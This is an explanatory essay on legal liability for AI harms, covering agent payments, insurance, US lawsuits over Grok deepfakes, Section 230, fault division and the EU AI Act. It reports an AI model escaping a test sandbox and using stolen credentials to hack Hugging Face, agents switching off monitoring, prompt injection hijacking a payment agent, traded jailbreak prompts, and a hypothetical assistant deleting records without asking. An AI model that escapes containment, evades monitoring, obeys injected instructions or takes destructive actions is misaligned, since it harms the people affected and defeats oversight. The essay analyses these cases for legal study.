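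A payment to a thief would seem to qualify if the woman had named the shop, although the published terms refer to agent error and don't mention hijacking. The terms can change at any time. American Express is well placed to make this promise because it issues the card, runs the network and deals directly with merchants, so it can see both the cardholder's and the merchant's side of the payment. When Fortune (2026) asked what covering these errors would cost, Luke Gebb, the executive in charge, said agents would improve over time. Suresh points out that the promise protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what the merchant might lose.

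### Insuring a single payment

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to arrange compensation before an agent spends anything. Researchers from Microsoft, Columbia, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote the paper. Some of them work at t54, a start-up that publishes the standard's software.

Under this standard, the user and the agent's provider first sign an agreement that defines success and failure. A third party then holds the provider's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. Escrow is enough for a job like making a slide deck, but a currency trade puts the user's own money at risk before anyone can check the result. For such jobs, an underwriter can offer to cover the loss for a premium. It may also require the provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if a covered failure occurs.

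In the researchers' simple pricing model,

premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount − collateral) × (1 + margin).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underwriter estimates a 2% chance that the $2,000 will be lost, requires $500 in collateral from the provider, and adds a 20% margin. The premium is 0.02 × $1,500 × 1.2, or $36. If the thief gets the money, the provider loses its $500, the underwriter pays $1,500, and the user loses only the premium. If she declines the cover, or the provider refuses to put up collateral, she must accept the whole risk to go ahead.

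Lichtenberg (2026) introduces the proposal in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* by saying nobody currently has to repay the user. That claim is too strong for credit cards, and few people would pay $36 for protection their card mostly provides already. The proposal could be more useful for trading, or for payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. FBT Gibbons notes that some stablecoin systems built for agents give users no right to reverse a payment.

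Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter judged the risk perfectly but charged no margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter went broke. When the premium was doubled, users bought cover for only 12.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 24%. Users can look very well protected even when their underwriter is heading for collapse. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing and users took its cover on 82% of transactions, but it ended with a balance of −67,483.

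The simulation used an assumed failure rate and treated failures as independent, although one attack can hit many agents at once. Hua and colleagues see estimating the risk as the main obstacle.

### What banks learned from fraud

Banks' experience does support one feature of the proposal. An agent's request to release the user's money needs a second approval, from either the user or the underwriter. The underwriter would pay for much of a theft, so it has good reason to check the request closely.

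In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers generally had to prove the bank wrong, which hardly any could do. With little reason to prevent fraud, banks there became careless and suffered waves of it. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security.

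That is good evidence for giving the loss to the cheapest cost avoider. With cash machines, that was clearly the bank, because it could build the checks. With a hijacked agent, the bank can notice an unfamiliar payee or an odd amount, but it normally can't see the hidden instruction or what the customer asked for. The agent's provider can see both and could make the agent ask before paying someone new. Yet payment rules divide most losses among customers, banks and merchants. Coyle worries that the companies that design and deploy these systems will escape responsibility.

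Banks that have to pay for attacks they can't see may refuse to deal with agents. Goodwin notes that banks can already restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards and accounts. Refusing would prevent thefts but also block the ordinary shopping people do through agents.

It would make more sense for the bank to refund the customer promptly and then recover the money from the provider if the provider's checks were inadequate. Card networks already move losses between banks through chargebacks, and they could require providers to accept a similar duty to pay when registering an agent. But if the customer runs an open-source agent on her own computer, there may be no provider to charge.

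Banks also have decades of data on stolen cards, while data on an agent can quickly go out of date when a new model or attack appears. And a refund fully repairs only some losses. If the hidden instruction had made the agent send the thief her bank statements instead of $2,000, a chargeback would not have undone the disclosure.

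## Lawsuits and statutes in the United States

Payment rules can get stolen money back, but someone whose bank statements have leaked or whose face appears in a fake picture usually has to sue. If the attacker can't be identified or has no money, the victim's lawyers will consider suing the developer under tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. State officials can also use consumer protection law.

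| Claim | What the plaintiff has to prove | How much the attacker's guilt matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her care, took too little, and so caused her harm | A lot, if the developer couldn't foresee the attack |
| Defective design | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused her harm | A lot, if the developer couldn't foresee the misuse |
| Failure to warn | The developer should have known of a danger and warned of it, and a warning would have prevented the harm | A lot, because a warning rarely stops an attacker |
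| Consumer deception | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | Little |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares | Disputed |

### Negligence and the attacker

A negligence claim is easiest to make when the harm is physical. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Duties to avoid emotional and reputational harm are more limited, which makes negligence claims harder for victims of fake pictures.

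The victim also has to prove causation, which has two parts. First, she must show that the harm wouldn't have happened if the developer had been careful. She may fail to show this if the attacker could easily have got the same malware from another model. Second, she must show a close enough connection between the developer's carelessness and the harm, and the attacker's own wrongdoing may break that connection.

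According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that someone else's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. A landlord who leaves the front door unlocked can't easily avoid liability for a burglary, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. AI developers are in a similar position because they build safeguards in expectation of attacks.

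Foreseeability matters at other stages too, because a company owes care to the people it foreseeably puts at risk, and the precautions it should take depend on how likely the harm looked beforehand. Much of the argument is therefore about how specifically the company had to foresee the harm. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. xAI could have known that men would ask Grok to undress women, even though it couldn't have known that a particular man would ask it to undress a particular woman on 2 January.

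Ordinary jailbreaks look foreseeable, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say in their own documents that some will succeed. Foreseeability would be harder to show for a technique that nobody had imagined. A developer that expected jailbreaks may still have taken reasonable care, for example by testing its model for thousands of hours, in which case the victim loses.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office called users' behaviour in the Grok scandal "all too predictable". The *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026), which began the first class action against xAI on 23 January, cites a July 2025 post in which a senior employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. The company launched its image tool eleven days after the post.

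Some courts refuse to hold a manufacturer liable even for misuse it could foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of gun makers, which some courts have protected partly because the judges thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard to manage. Each state has its own tort law, so a victim of a jailbreak might win in one state and lose in another.

### Defective design and failure to warn

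Product liability can spare the victim from proving carelessness. She generally has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous when the maker supplied it, that someone used it in a foreseeable way, and that the defect harmed her. In most states she needn't have bought or used the product, which makes the claim useful to third parties. But many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer design was feasible. This test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, so the victim often has to prove something similar to carelessness anyway.

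The plaintiffs in the first class action say competitors already used safer designs, such as removing sexual material from the training data, paying outside experts to attack the model before release, blocking suspicious prompts and checking finished images. They also say xAI could have kept Grok from posting its edits publicly and let it delete a picture when the person shown asked. xAI can't easily blame attackers for those last two choices, because nobody had to defeat a safeguard to make Grok post in public.

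Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead.

A maker usually isn't liable for dangers that somebody else created by substantially altering its product. This rule could protect companies that publish open-weight models. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing plaintiffs in a second class action over Grok, has added one such company, Stability AI, as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that Stability trained its models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other people then built "nudify" apps on them. If that is true, part of the danger was already in the models when Stability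 released them. Stability has a much better defence if the app makers themselves added the ability to generate nude images.

A failure-to-warn claim is more useful to customers than to strangers. No notice in the Grok app would have protected a woman from a man who wanted to undress her in a picture. A warning about EchoLeak could have helped Microsoft's customers, but if the flaw affected none of them, as Microsoft says, they have no loss to sue over.

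A developer's safety documents can help or hurt its defense, depending on who sues. A business that has read in them that prompt injection can't be fully prevented will struggle to argue that it wasn't warned, but a third party can use the same statement to prove that the developer foresaw the attack.

### What the companies promised

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, X and two companies formerly called xAI, alleging that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. This claim largely avoids the question of the attacker's role, because a company that lies about its safeguards does wrong when it makes the statement, regardless of who later types the prompt.

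Virginia alleges that X's January statements about stopping Grok from undressing real people were misleading, because users could still use it that way in the separate app and on the website. It also alleges that users openly traded jailbreak prompts and the companies didn't promptly fix the weaknesses, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). If Virginia can prove this, the companies will find it hard to argue that later uses of those prompts were unforeseeable.

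Virginia quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," its lawyers wrote. SpaceX's reply that abusers deliberately got around its protections would answer a negligence claim better than a deception claim, unless the company can show that the protections worked as it described.

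Oregon goes further and challenges the release of the tool itself. Popular AI explains that the state calls offering Grok without adequate safeguards an unconscionable trade practice, in addition to its claims about misleading assurances and undisclosed defects. A company that loses only over its promises could respond by promising less, but if Oregon wins its claim about the release, the company would have to change the product or withdraw it.

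Virginia law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law up to $25,000. The totals depend on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately, so 40 of them could cost SpaceX up to $1 million, a small sum for the company. The court orders that both states want, along with the return of any gains from the violations, could cost it far more.

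Deception claims are less helpful to people who never used the product. Geidner quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as saying the suit was for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and were misled. Someone without an account can't easily say that she relied on X's assurances. She may benefit if the court forces the company to fix Grok, but the penalties won't compensate her.

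The City of Baltimore (2026) had made a related argument in March, alleging that the companies' rules against non-consensual sexual content were deceptive because the companies were breaking those rules themselves through Grok.

### Public nuisance and California v. OpenAI

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A state can ask a court to stop it. A private person generally has to show that she suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, as the women in the first class action say they did.

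States and cities have also used nuisance law against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint they had promoted for use inside homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. The publisher of an open-weight model can make the same argument about control, but the developer of a closed model can't, because the model stays on machines the developer controls.

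On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under nuisance law over the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test, with no outside attacker involved. It then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue.

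Foreseeability is central to this case too. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also calls it the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of "80 known incidents".

Any of those incidents that OpenAI knew about before July could show that it should have expected something like the break-in. Later ones can't, but they could support an order to prevent further harm. The same is true of OpenAI's disclosure in October that some of its agents had been able to switch off monitoring.

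OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. It also says the suit seems to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it comes close to admitting that the danger was well known. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that competitors have the same problem, because Judge Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that an entire industry can be careless.

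OpenAI would probably gain little by blaming its models. An article in Techdirt's *negligence* archive describes an August ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the main federal hacking law treats a person, not an AI agent, as the one who accesses a computer. Deciding which person did so is difficult.

If California wins its case against OpenAI, people harmed through jailbreaks could use its argument that a developer's own tests and incident reports make later harm foreseeable. But in their cases, unlike California's, the developer could blame a criminal who chose to cause the harm.

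### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, may give a developer a defence that ends many of these claims early. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a social media post therefore usually has to sue the author, not the network. A company loses this protection for material it helped create or develop.

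A chatbot's answer doesn't clearly belong to either category. The developer can argue that the user supplied the request and that the model only rearranged other people's writing. The victim can reply that nobody else wrote the sentence that hurt her. In Stanford HAI's essay, Henderson notes that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested generative AI probably wouldn't get the protection, though his passing comment isn't binding. Henderson thinks a system that combines snippets of other people's text, as a search engine does, would still have a plausible claim to immunity.

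The victim seems to have the better argument in the case of Grok's pictures. A user supplied a photograph and a request, but the photograph was harmless until Grok changed it, and Grok's own account posted the result. The defence is more plausible if a user makes a picture elsewhere and uploads it to X, because X is then hosting content that someone else provided.

Henderson also points out that training a model to be safer could weaken the developer's claim to immunity, because the more a developer shapes a model's answers, the more they look like the developer's own speech. This could give developers a reason to hold back on safety, but one that did so would look careless if the immunity failed.

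Courts have started to let some claims about AI output proceed. In July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The order doesn't settle how Section 230 applies to other models or to answers obtained with a jailbreak.

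Suing over a company's promises doesn't always avoid Section 230. A California judge dismissed claims that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps, although the plaintiffs may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Google was hosting other people's apps, whereas Virginia and Oregon can argue that Grok's pictures came from the defendants' own product.

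The Section 230 defence is also less useful if a developer has to wait to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) dismissed appeals by Meta and held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. A developer that loses this argument early in a federal court in California may therefore have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

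### The class actions against xAI

The first class action hasn't reached the question of whether xAI is liable. On 30 July a judge let the women keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the judge refused xAI's requests to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas (KQED, 2026).

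The lead plaintiff says she lost five hours of unpaid work, was distressed, and fears that the picture will resurface. Few lawyers would take her case alone for that amount. Her lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok showed in sexualised or revealing pictures without their consent.

The plaintiffs also rely on a California law that sets minimum damages of $750 for using someone's likeness to sell a product. If 100,000 people qualified, the minimum would be $75 million. But the plaintiffs have to show that xAI knowingly used their likenesses to advertise or sell Grok. They say the ability to make these pictures attracted subscribers. A court could find that selling a tool that alters photographs isn't the same as using a particular woman's photograph to sell the tool.

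Three people, two of them minors, filed the second class action on 16 March. They later added Stability AI as a defendant and two more plaintiffs, including Jane Doe 4, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok on her childhood photograph. The plaintiffs also allege that xAI obstructed the police investigation. In August another proposed class action accused xAI of reusing abusive pictures to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. None of these allegations has been proven.

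### Minnesota bans the tool

In May 2026, Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban apps and websites that let people "nudify" pictures. The law took effect on 1 August and allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Under a ban like this, the state doesn't have to argue that undressing tools are a foreseeable danger, because the legislature has already decided that they are.

xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. On 4 September he also declined to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that if xAI had really feared irreparable harm, it would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state.

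These rulings leave xAI's free speech challenge undecided. The company says the law is too broad and could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire. It gives the example of an AI picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI also calculates that 100,000 unlawful pictures could cost a business $50 billion. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to the company, agrees that the legislature didn't draft the law narrowly enough.

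If a user jailbreaks a general image editor into undressing someone, which it normally refuses to do, a court may have to decide whether the company "allowed" the result. A very strict reading of that word would make the company liable for every successful attack, however good its safeguards were, while a very lenient one would let it avoid liability with a filter that anyone could beat by rephrasing a request.

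### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

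The Act would have done little for many of the women in Grok's pictures. Its removal duty hadn't started at the time of the January scandal. Its definition of an intimate picture generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside it. The Act also doesn't ban making a picture that nobody publishes, although Representative Maria Salazar said at the time that it made it illegal to "make, share, OR keep these images up".

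Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November. She alleges that Grok removed her hijab in some pictures and put her in bikinis and lingerie in others. She says that when she reported the pictures, X at first hid them only from her (Bot Mutiny, *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). A picture of a woman's uncovered hair isn't an intimate picture under the Act, although removing a hijab can be deeply humiliating.

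Even when the Act applies, it helps only after a picture has been published and the victim has found it. It doesn't give her a right to sue the platform for damages. It also doesn't require developers to build better safeguards, although a platform that has to remove thousands of its own chatbot's pictures would have a good reason to build them.

### Bills in Congress

By early 2026, members of Congress had proposed general laws on AI liability and laws overriding the states' AI laws, but Congress had passed neither. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective design and failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. The bill would settle whether AI software is a product, but courts would still have to decide what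 a reasonable safeguard is and which attacks a developer should foresee.

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people sue over sexual fakes of themselves and claim at least $150,000. It mainly targets people who knowingly make, request or share the pictures. A victim would therefore have a much stronger claim against the person who typed the prompt, but could still collect only if that person could be found and had the money to pay.

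Other politicians want to stop states from regulating AI separately. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, although the order can't repeal them.

Negligence, product liability, nuisance and most consumer protection claims come from state law, and companies that operate nationwide reasonably complain about having to follow 50 sets of rules. But if Congress overrode these laws as they apply to AI without creating a federal claim to replace them, many victims could sue only the attacker.

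## How fault is divided among several parties

A victim who sues a company and wins may still collect only a fraction of her loss. Several parties are usually at fault, and the attacker is usually the most to blame. A US jury typically assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the law then uses those percentages to determine what each one owes.

### One loss, four results

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a coding assistant and gets it to write malware, which he uses to wipe a dental practice's files. The practice loses $100,000. A jury assigns 80% of the fault to the criminal, who has no money, 10% to the company that deployed the assistant, because it was careless with its filters, and 10% to the practice, because it kept no backups.

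The practice's award depends first on how the law treats the practice's own fault. Under comparative negligence, it loses 10% of its award, which leaves $90,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule from English law, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing.

Courts and legislatures also have to decide who pays the criminal's share. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the company owes $10,000 and the practice does not recover the criminal's $80,000 from it. Under joint and several liability, the practice can collect the full $90,000 from the company, which can then try to recover $80,000 of it from the criminal. Some courts and statutes take a middle course and divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The company and the practice are equally at fault here, so each would absorb $40,000 of the criminal's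 share.

| Rules | The company pays | The practice bears |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, uncollectible share divided | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |

The company was equally careless in every row, so what it pays depends largely on which state's law applies. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, under contributory negligence. Ten states generally reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault, however large it is. Another 35 generally give nothing to a victim whose share reaches 50% or, in most of them, 51%. South Dakota lets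 victims recover only if their own negligence was slight.

Under a 50% cut-off, a victim who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a lot. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). The usual defence of a cut-off is that at some point people are responsible for their own harm.

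Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) lists seven states where any liable defendant may have to pay every defendant's share of the damages and 14 where each pays only its own. The other 29 mix the two rules, often by making a defendant pay the others' shares only if its own share of fault reaches a set percentage. A company that is 10% at fault would normally fall below that threshold. California instead makes each defendant liable for all economic losses, such as the cost of wiped files, but only for its own share of the damages for distress over, say, a fake picture.

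All four contributory negligence states are among the seven with full joint and several liability. In those four, a dental practice with good backups could collect the whole $100,000 from the company, but one that was 1% at fault would collect nothing. The other three, Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, use comparative negligence. The $90,000 result is therefore fairly rare, though the rules in some of the 29 mixed states can also produce it.

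### When one party meant to do harm

The main problem with dividing fault between a criminal and a careless company is that juries may assign the criminal most of it, such as 80%. Some states let juries weigh a deliberate wrong against a company's carelessness, and almost any careless company looks fairly innocent next to a criminal. Utah's courts have read the state's fault statute to allow this comparison, in a case about an employer's duty to hire and supervise staff with care. Utah also uses several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the company pays less when the jury assigns more fault to the attacker.

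In 2000, the American Law Institute, whose Restatements are influential summaries of US law, proposed that anyone liable for failing to protect a person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" (a deliberate wrong) should also pay the wrongdoer's share. Under this rule, the company in the example would owe $90,000 if the court accepted that it had a duty to protect strangers from jailbreakers. In a case reported by Indiana Courts (2013), a victim's estate asked Indiana to adopt the rule, but Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer still list the state under pure several liability.

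*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* points out that a claim is generally worth more under joint and several liability, and that this changes how much care defendants take. In the earlier three-party example, a deployer that skipped its $1 million confirmation step faced $4 million in expected liability only because it had to pay for the whole loss. If juries put 90% of the fault on judgment-proof attackers, several liability cuts the $4 million to $400,000, and the deployer saves money by skipping the step.

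### Jurors who blame the AI

Some jurors may want to put part of the fault on the AI. US law doesn't allow this, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, taught them what counts as legally relevant fault, and gave each juror two of four invented cases. In every case the victim had lost $100,000.

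In one case, a fan used AI and other software to fake an influencer's voice crying that she had been kidnapped, and an unknown scammer played a recording of it to her husband, who paid. In another, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared. In the third, a man damaged his kidneys after getting diet advice, and in the fourth, an unpublished novel leaked through a model's training data.

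The experiment had three phases. First, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Then they learned that the AI system couldn't be legally at fault and divided the full 100% among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant could owe.

In the first phase, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Jurors blamed it in 37% of verdicts about the deleted records but in under 10% of those about the diet. One juror gave the AI system 65% of the fault because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first". How much jurors blamed the AI was only weakly related to how humanlike they considered the AI tools they used themselves.

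Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Blame leakage is hard to measure, as three jurors who began with identical verdicts on the leaked novel illustrate.

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
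| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share proportionally. Juror C cut the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's. Under comparative negligence, that change would reduce the victim's award by another $15,000.

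If the AI system's blame belongs entirely to its deployer, jurors B and C both shifted some of it to the user, the victim or both. By that measure, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73%). It went only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up everyone's share is treated as neutral, only juror C counts as having shifted blame, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

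The higher figure assumes that a deployer should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for its staff, a moral and legal position that jurors may not share. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shifted blame away from deployers. But this step had no comparison group, so some jurors may have changed their minds only because they read the case a second time. The shift of blame to users resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human is blamed when an automated system fails.

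Adding an AI system's share of the fault to the deployer's could push the deployer past a state's threshold for joint and several liability. An employer crossed Pennsylvania's 60% threshold this way in *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021). The jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two for a total of 64%.

### Do jurors bend their verdicts?

A juror who knows the rules might adjust the percentages of fault to make sure the victim gets paid. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two thirds of the jurors a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence. The others learned only comparative negligence and several liability, neither of which has a threshold.

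Jurors who had learned of a threshold moved a party's share of fault across it in 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) for the same thresholds in the comparison group. Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, by assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the novel would be safe. The case description mentioned no such assurance. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold gave the legal rule as a reason.

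The low count is weaker evidence than it looks, because many verdicts were not close to a threshold. Only 23% of the verdicts meant to test contributory negligence gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which a sympathetic juror could most easily have reduced it to zero. The results for the rules with thresholds around 50% are also compatible with an effect of 12 percentage points or more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering damages.

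Real jurors may also know less about the consequences than these did. In Colorado, for example, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* forbids telling the jury what effect its division of fault among defendants will have.

### A proposal for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. A victim could then collect a poor user's share from a richer deployer, so she would lose less if jurors shifted blame from the AI system to the user. The rule wouldn't help if they shifted blame to her instead. Nevada and Oregon make similar exceptions for some pollution cases, and European product law also has a joint liability rule.

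They also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent carelessness to make a company pay. In 58 verdicts, jurors cleared the deployer before learning about joint and several liability, and they assigned it some fault afterwards in only two of those. However, the experiment gave them no information about who could afford to pay, and jurors in a real trial may well guess that an AI company is richer than its user.

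Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could burden small and medium-sized firms and slow innovation. A start-up that was 10% at fault could owe $90,000 of a $100,000 loss, although a careful one would owe nothing. They believe that stronger incentives to prevent harm and insure against it would justify these drawbacks, but their experiment measured neither.

The proposal may not help the dental practice much. It covers harms the parties caused unintentionally, so the criminal's 80% share of the fault seems to fall outside it, and the practice would still need something like the Restatement's rule.

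The experiment is an uncertain guide to jailbreak cases. None of its users meant to cause harm, and in the kidnapping case the participants couldn't assign fault to the scammer. If they could have blamed a criminal, they might have blamed the AI system, the deployer and the victim less. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, whereas a real jury is more varied and has to discuss its verdict.

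The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one company. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can divide the loss by contract. Negotiating that division is less realistic for a small business that has to accept standard terms.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has passed a law on how to divide fault between these two companies, though only for discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions that an automated tool materially influences. The law firm Ogletree says it protects employees and job applicants as well as ordinary consumers.

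If a rejected applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the developer and the deployer will each bear fault according to their part in the violation. For example, if the applicant loses $100,000 and the developer is 30% at fault, the developer's share is $30,000 and the share of the employer that used the tool is $70,000. The law doesn't create new joint and several liability, so the applicant may not be able to collect one company's share from the other.

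The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer rejected applicants using a tool sold for scheduling shifts, the developer would owe nothing under this provision.

The law also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, so the developer in the example couldn't use an indemnity to pass its $30,000 back to the employer. An exception applies if the developer met the law's documentation duties and the deployer used the tool for something the developer hadn't intended. Both companies can still buy insurance.

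A legislature that wanted to deal with jailbreaks shouldn't copy the intended-use test. No developer intends or advertises a jailbreak, so under that test a company could leave a well-known weakness unfixed and owe nothing. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether the company could have foreseen the attack.

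## European duties and product liability

Foreseeability matters in European law too, but the European Union has put more of the detail into legislation. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, sets out what companies must do before harm occurs. A new product liability directive governs when a victim can claim compensation afterwards.

The Act gives "deployer" its own meaning, which is a person or organization that uses an AI system in the course of its work. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A software company that builds an email assistant on a rented model and sells it is the assistant's provider. A law firm that buys the assistant is its deployer, but someone who uses it only for personal purposes is neither.

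### Duties before any harm

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Test the most capable general-purpose models with simulated attacks | The model's developer | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Keep undressing tools off the market | Providers | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Make high-risk systems robust against manipulation | Providers | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
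| Supervise high-risk systems and keep logs | Deployers | The same dates |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, for example with poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but its description of these attacks fits it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe.

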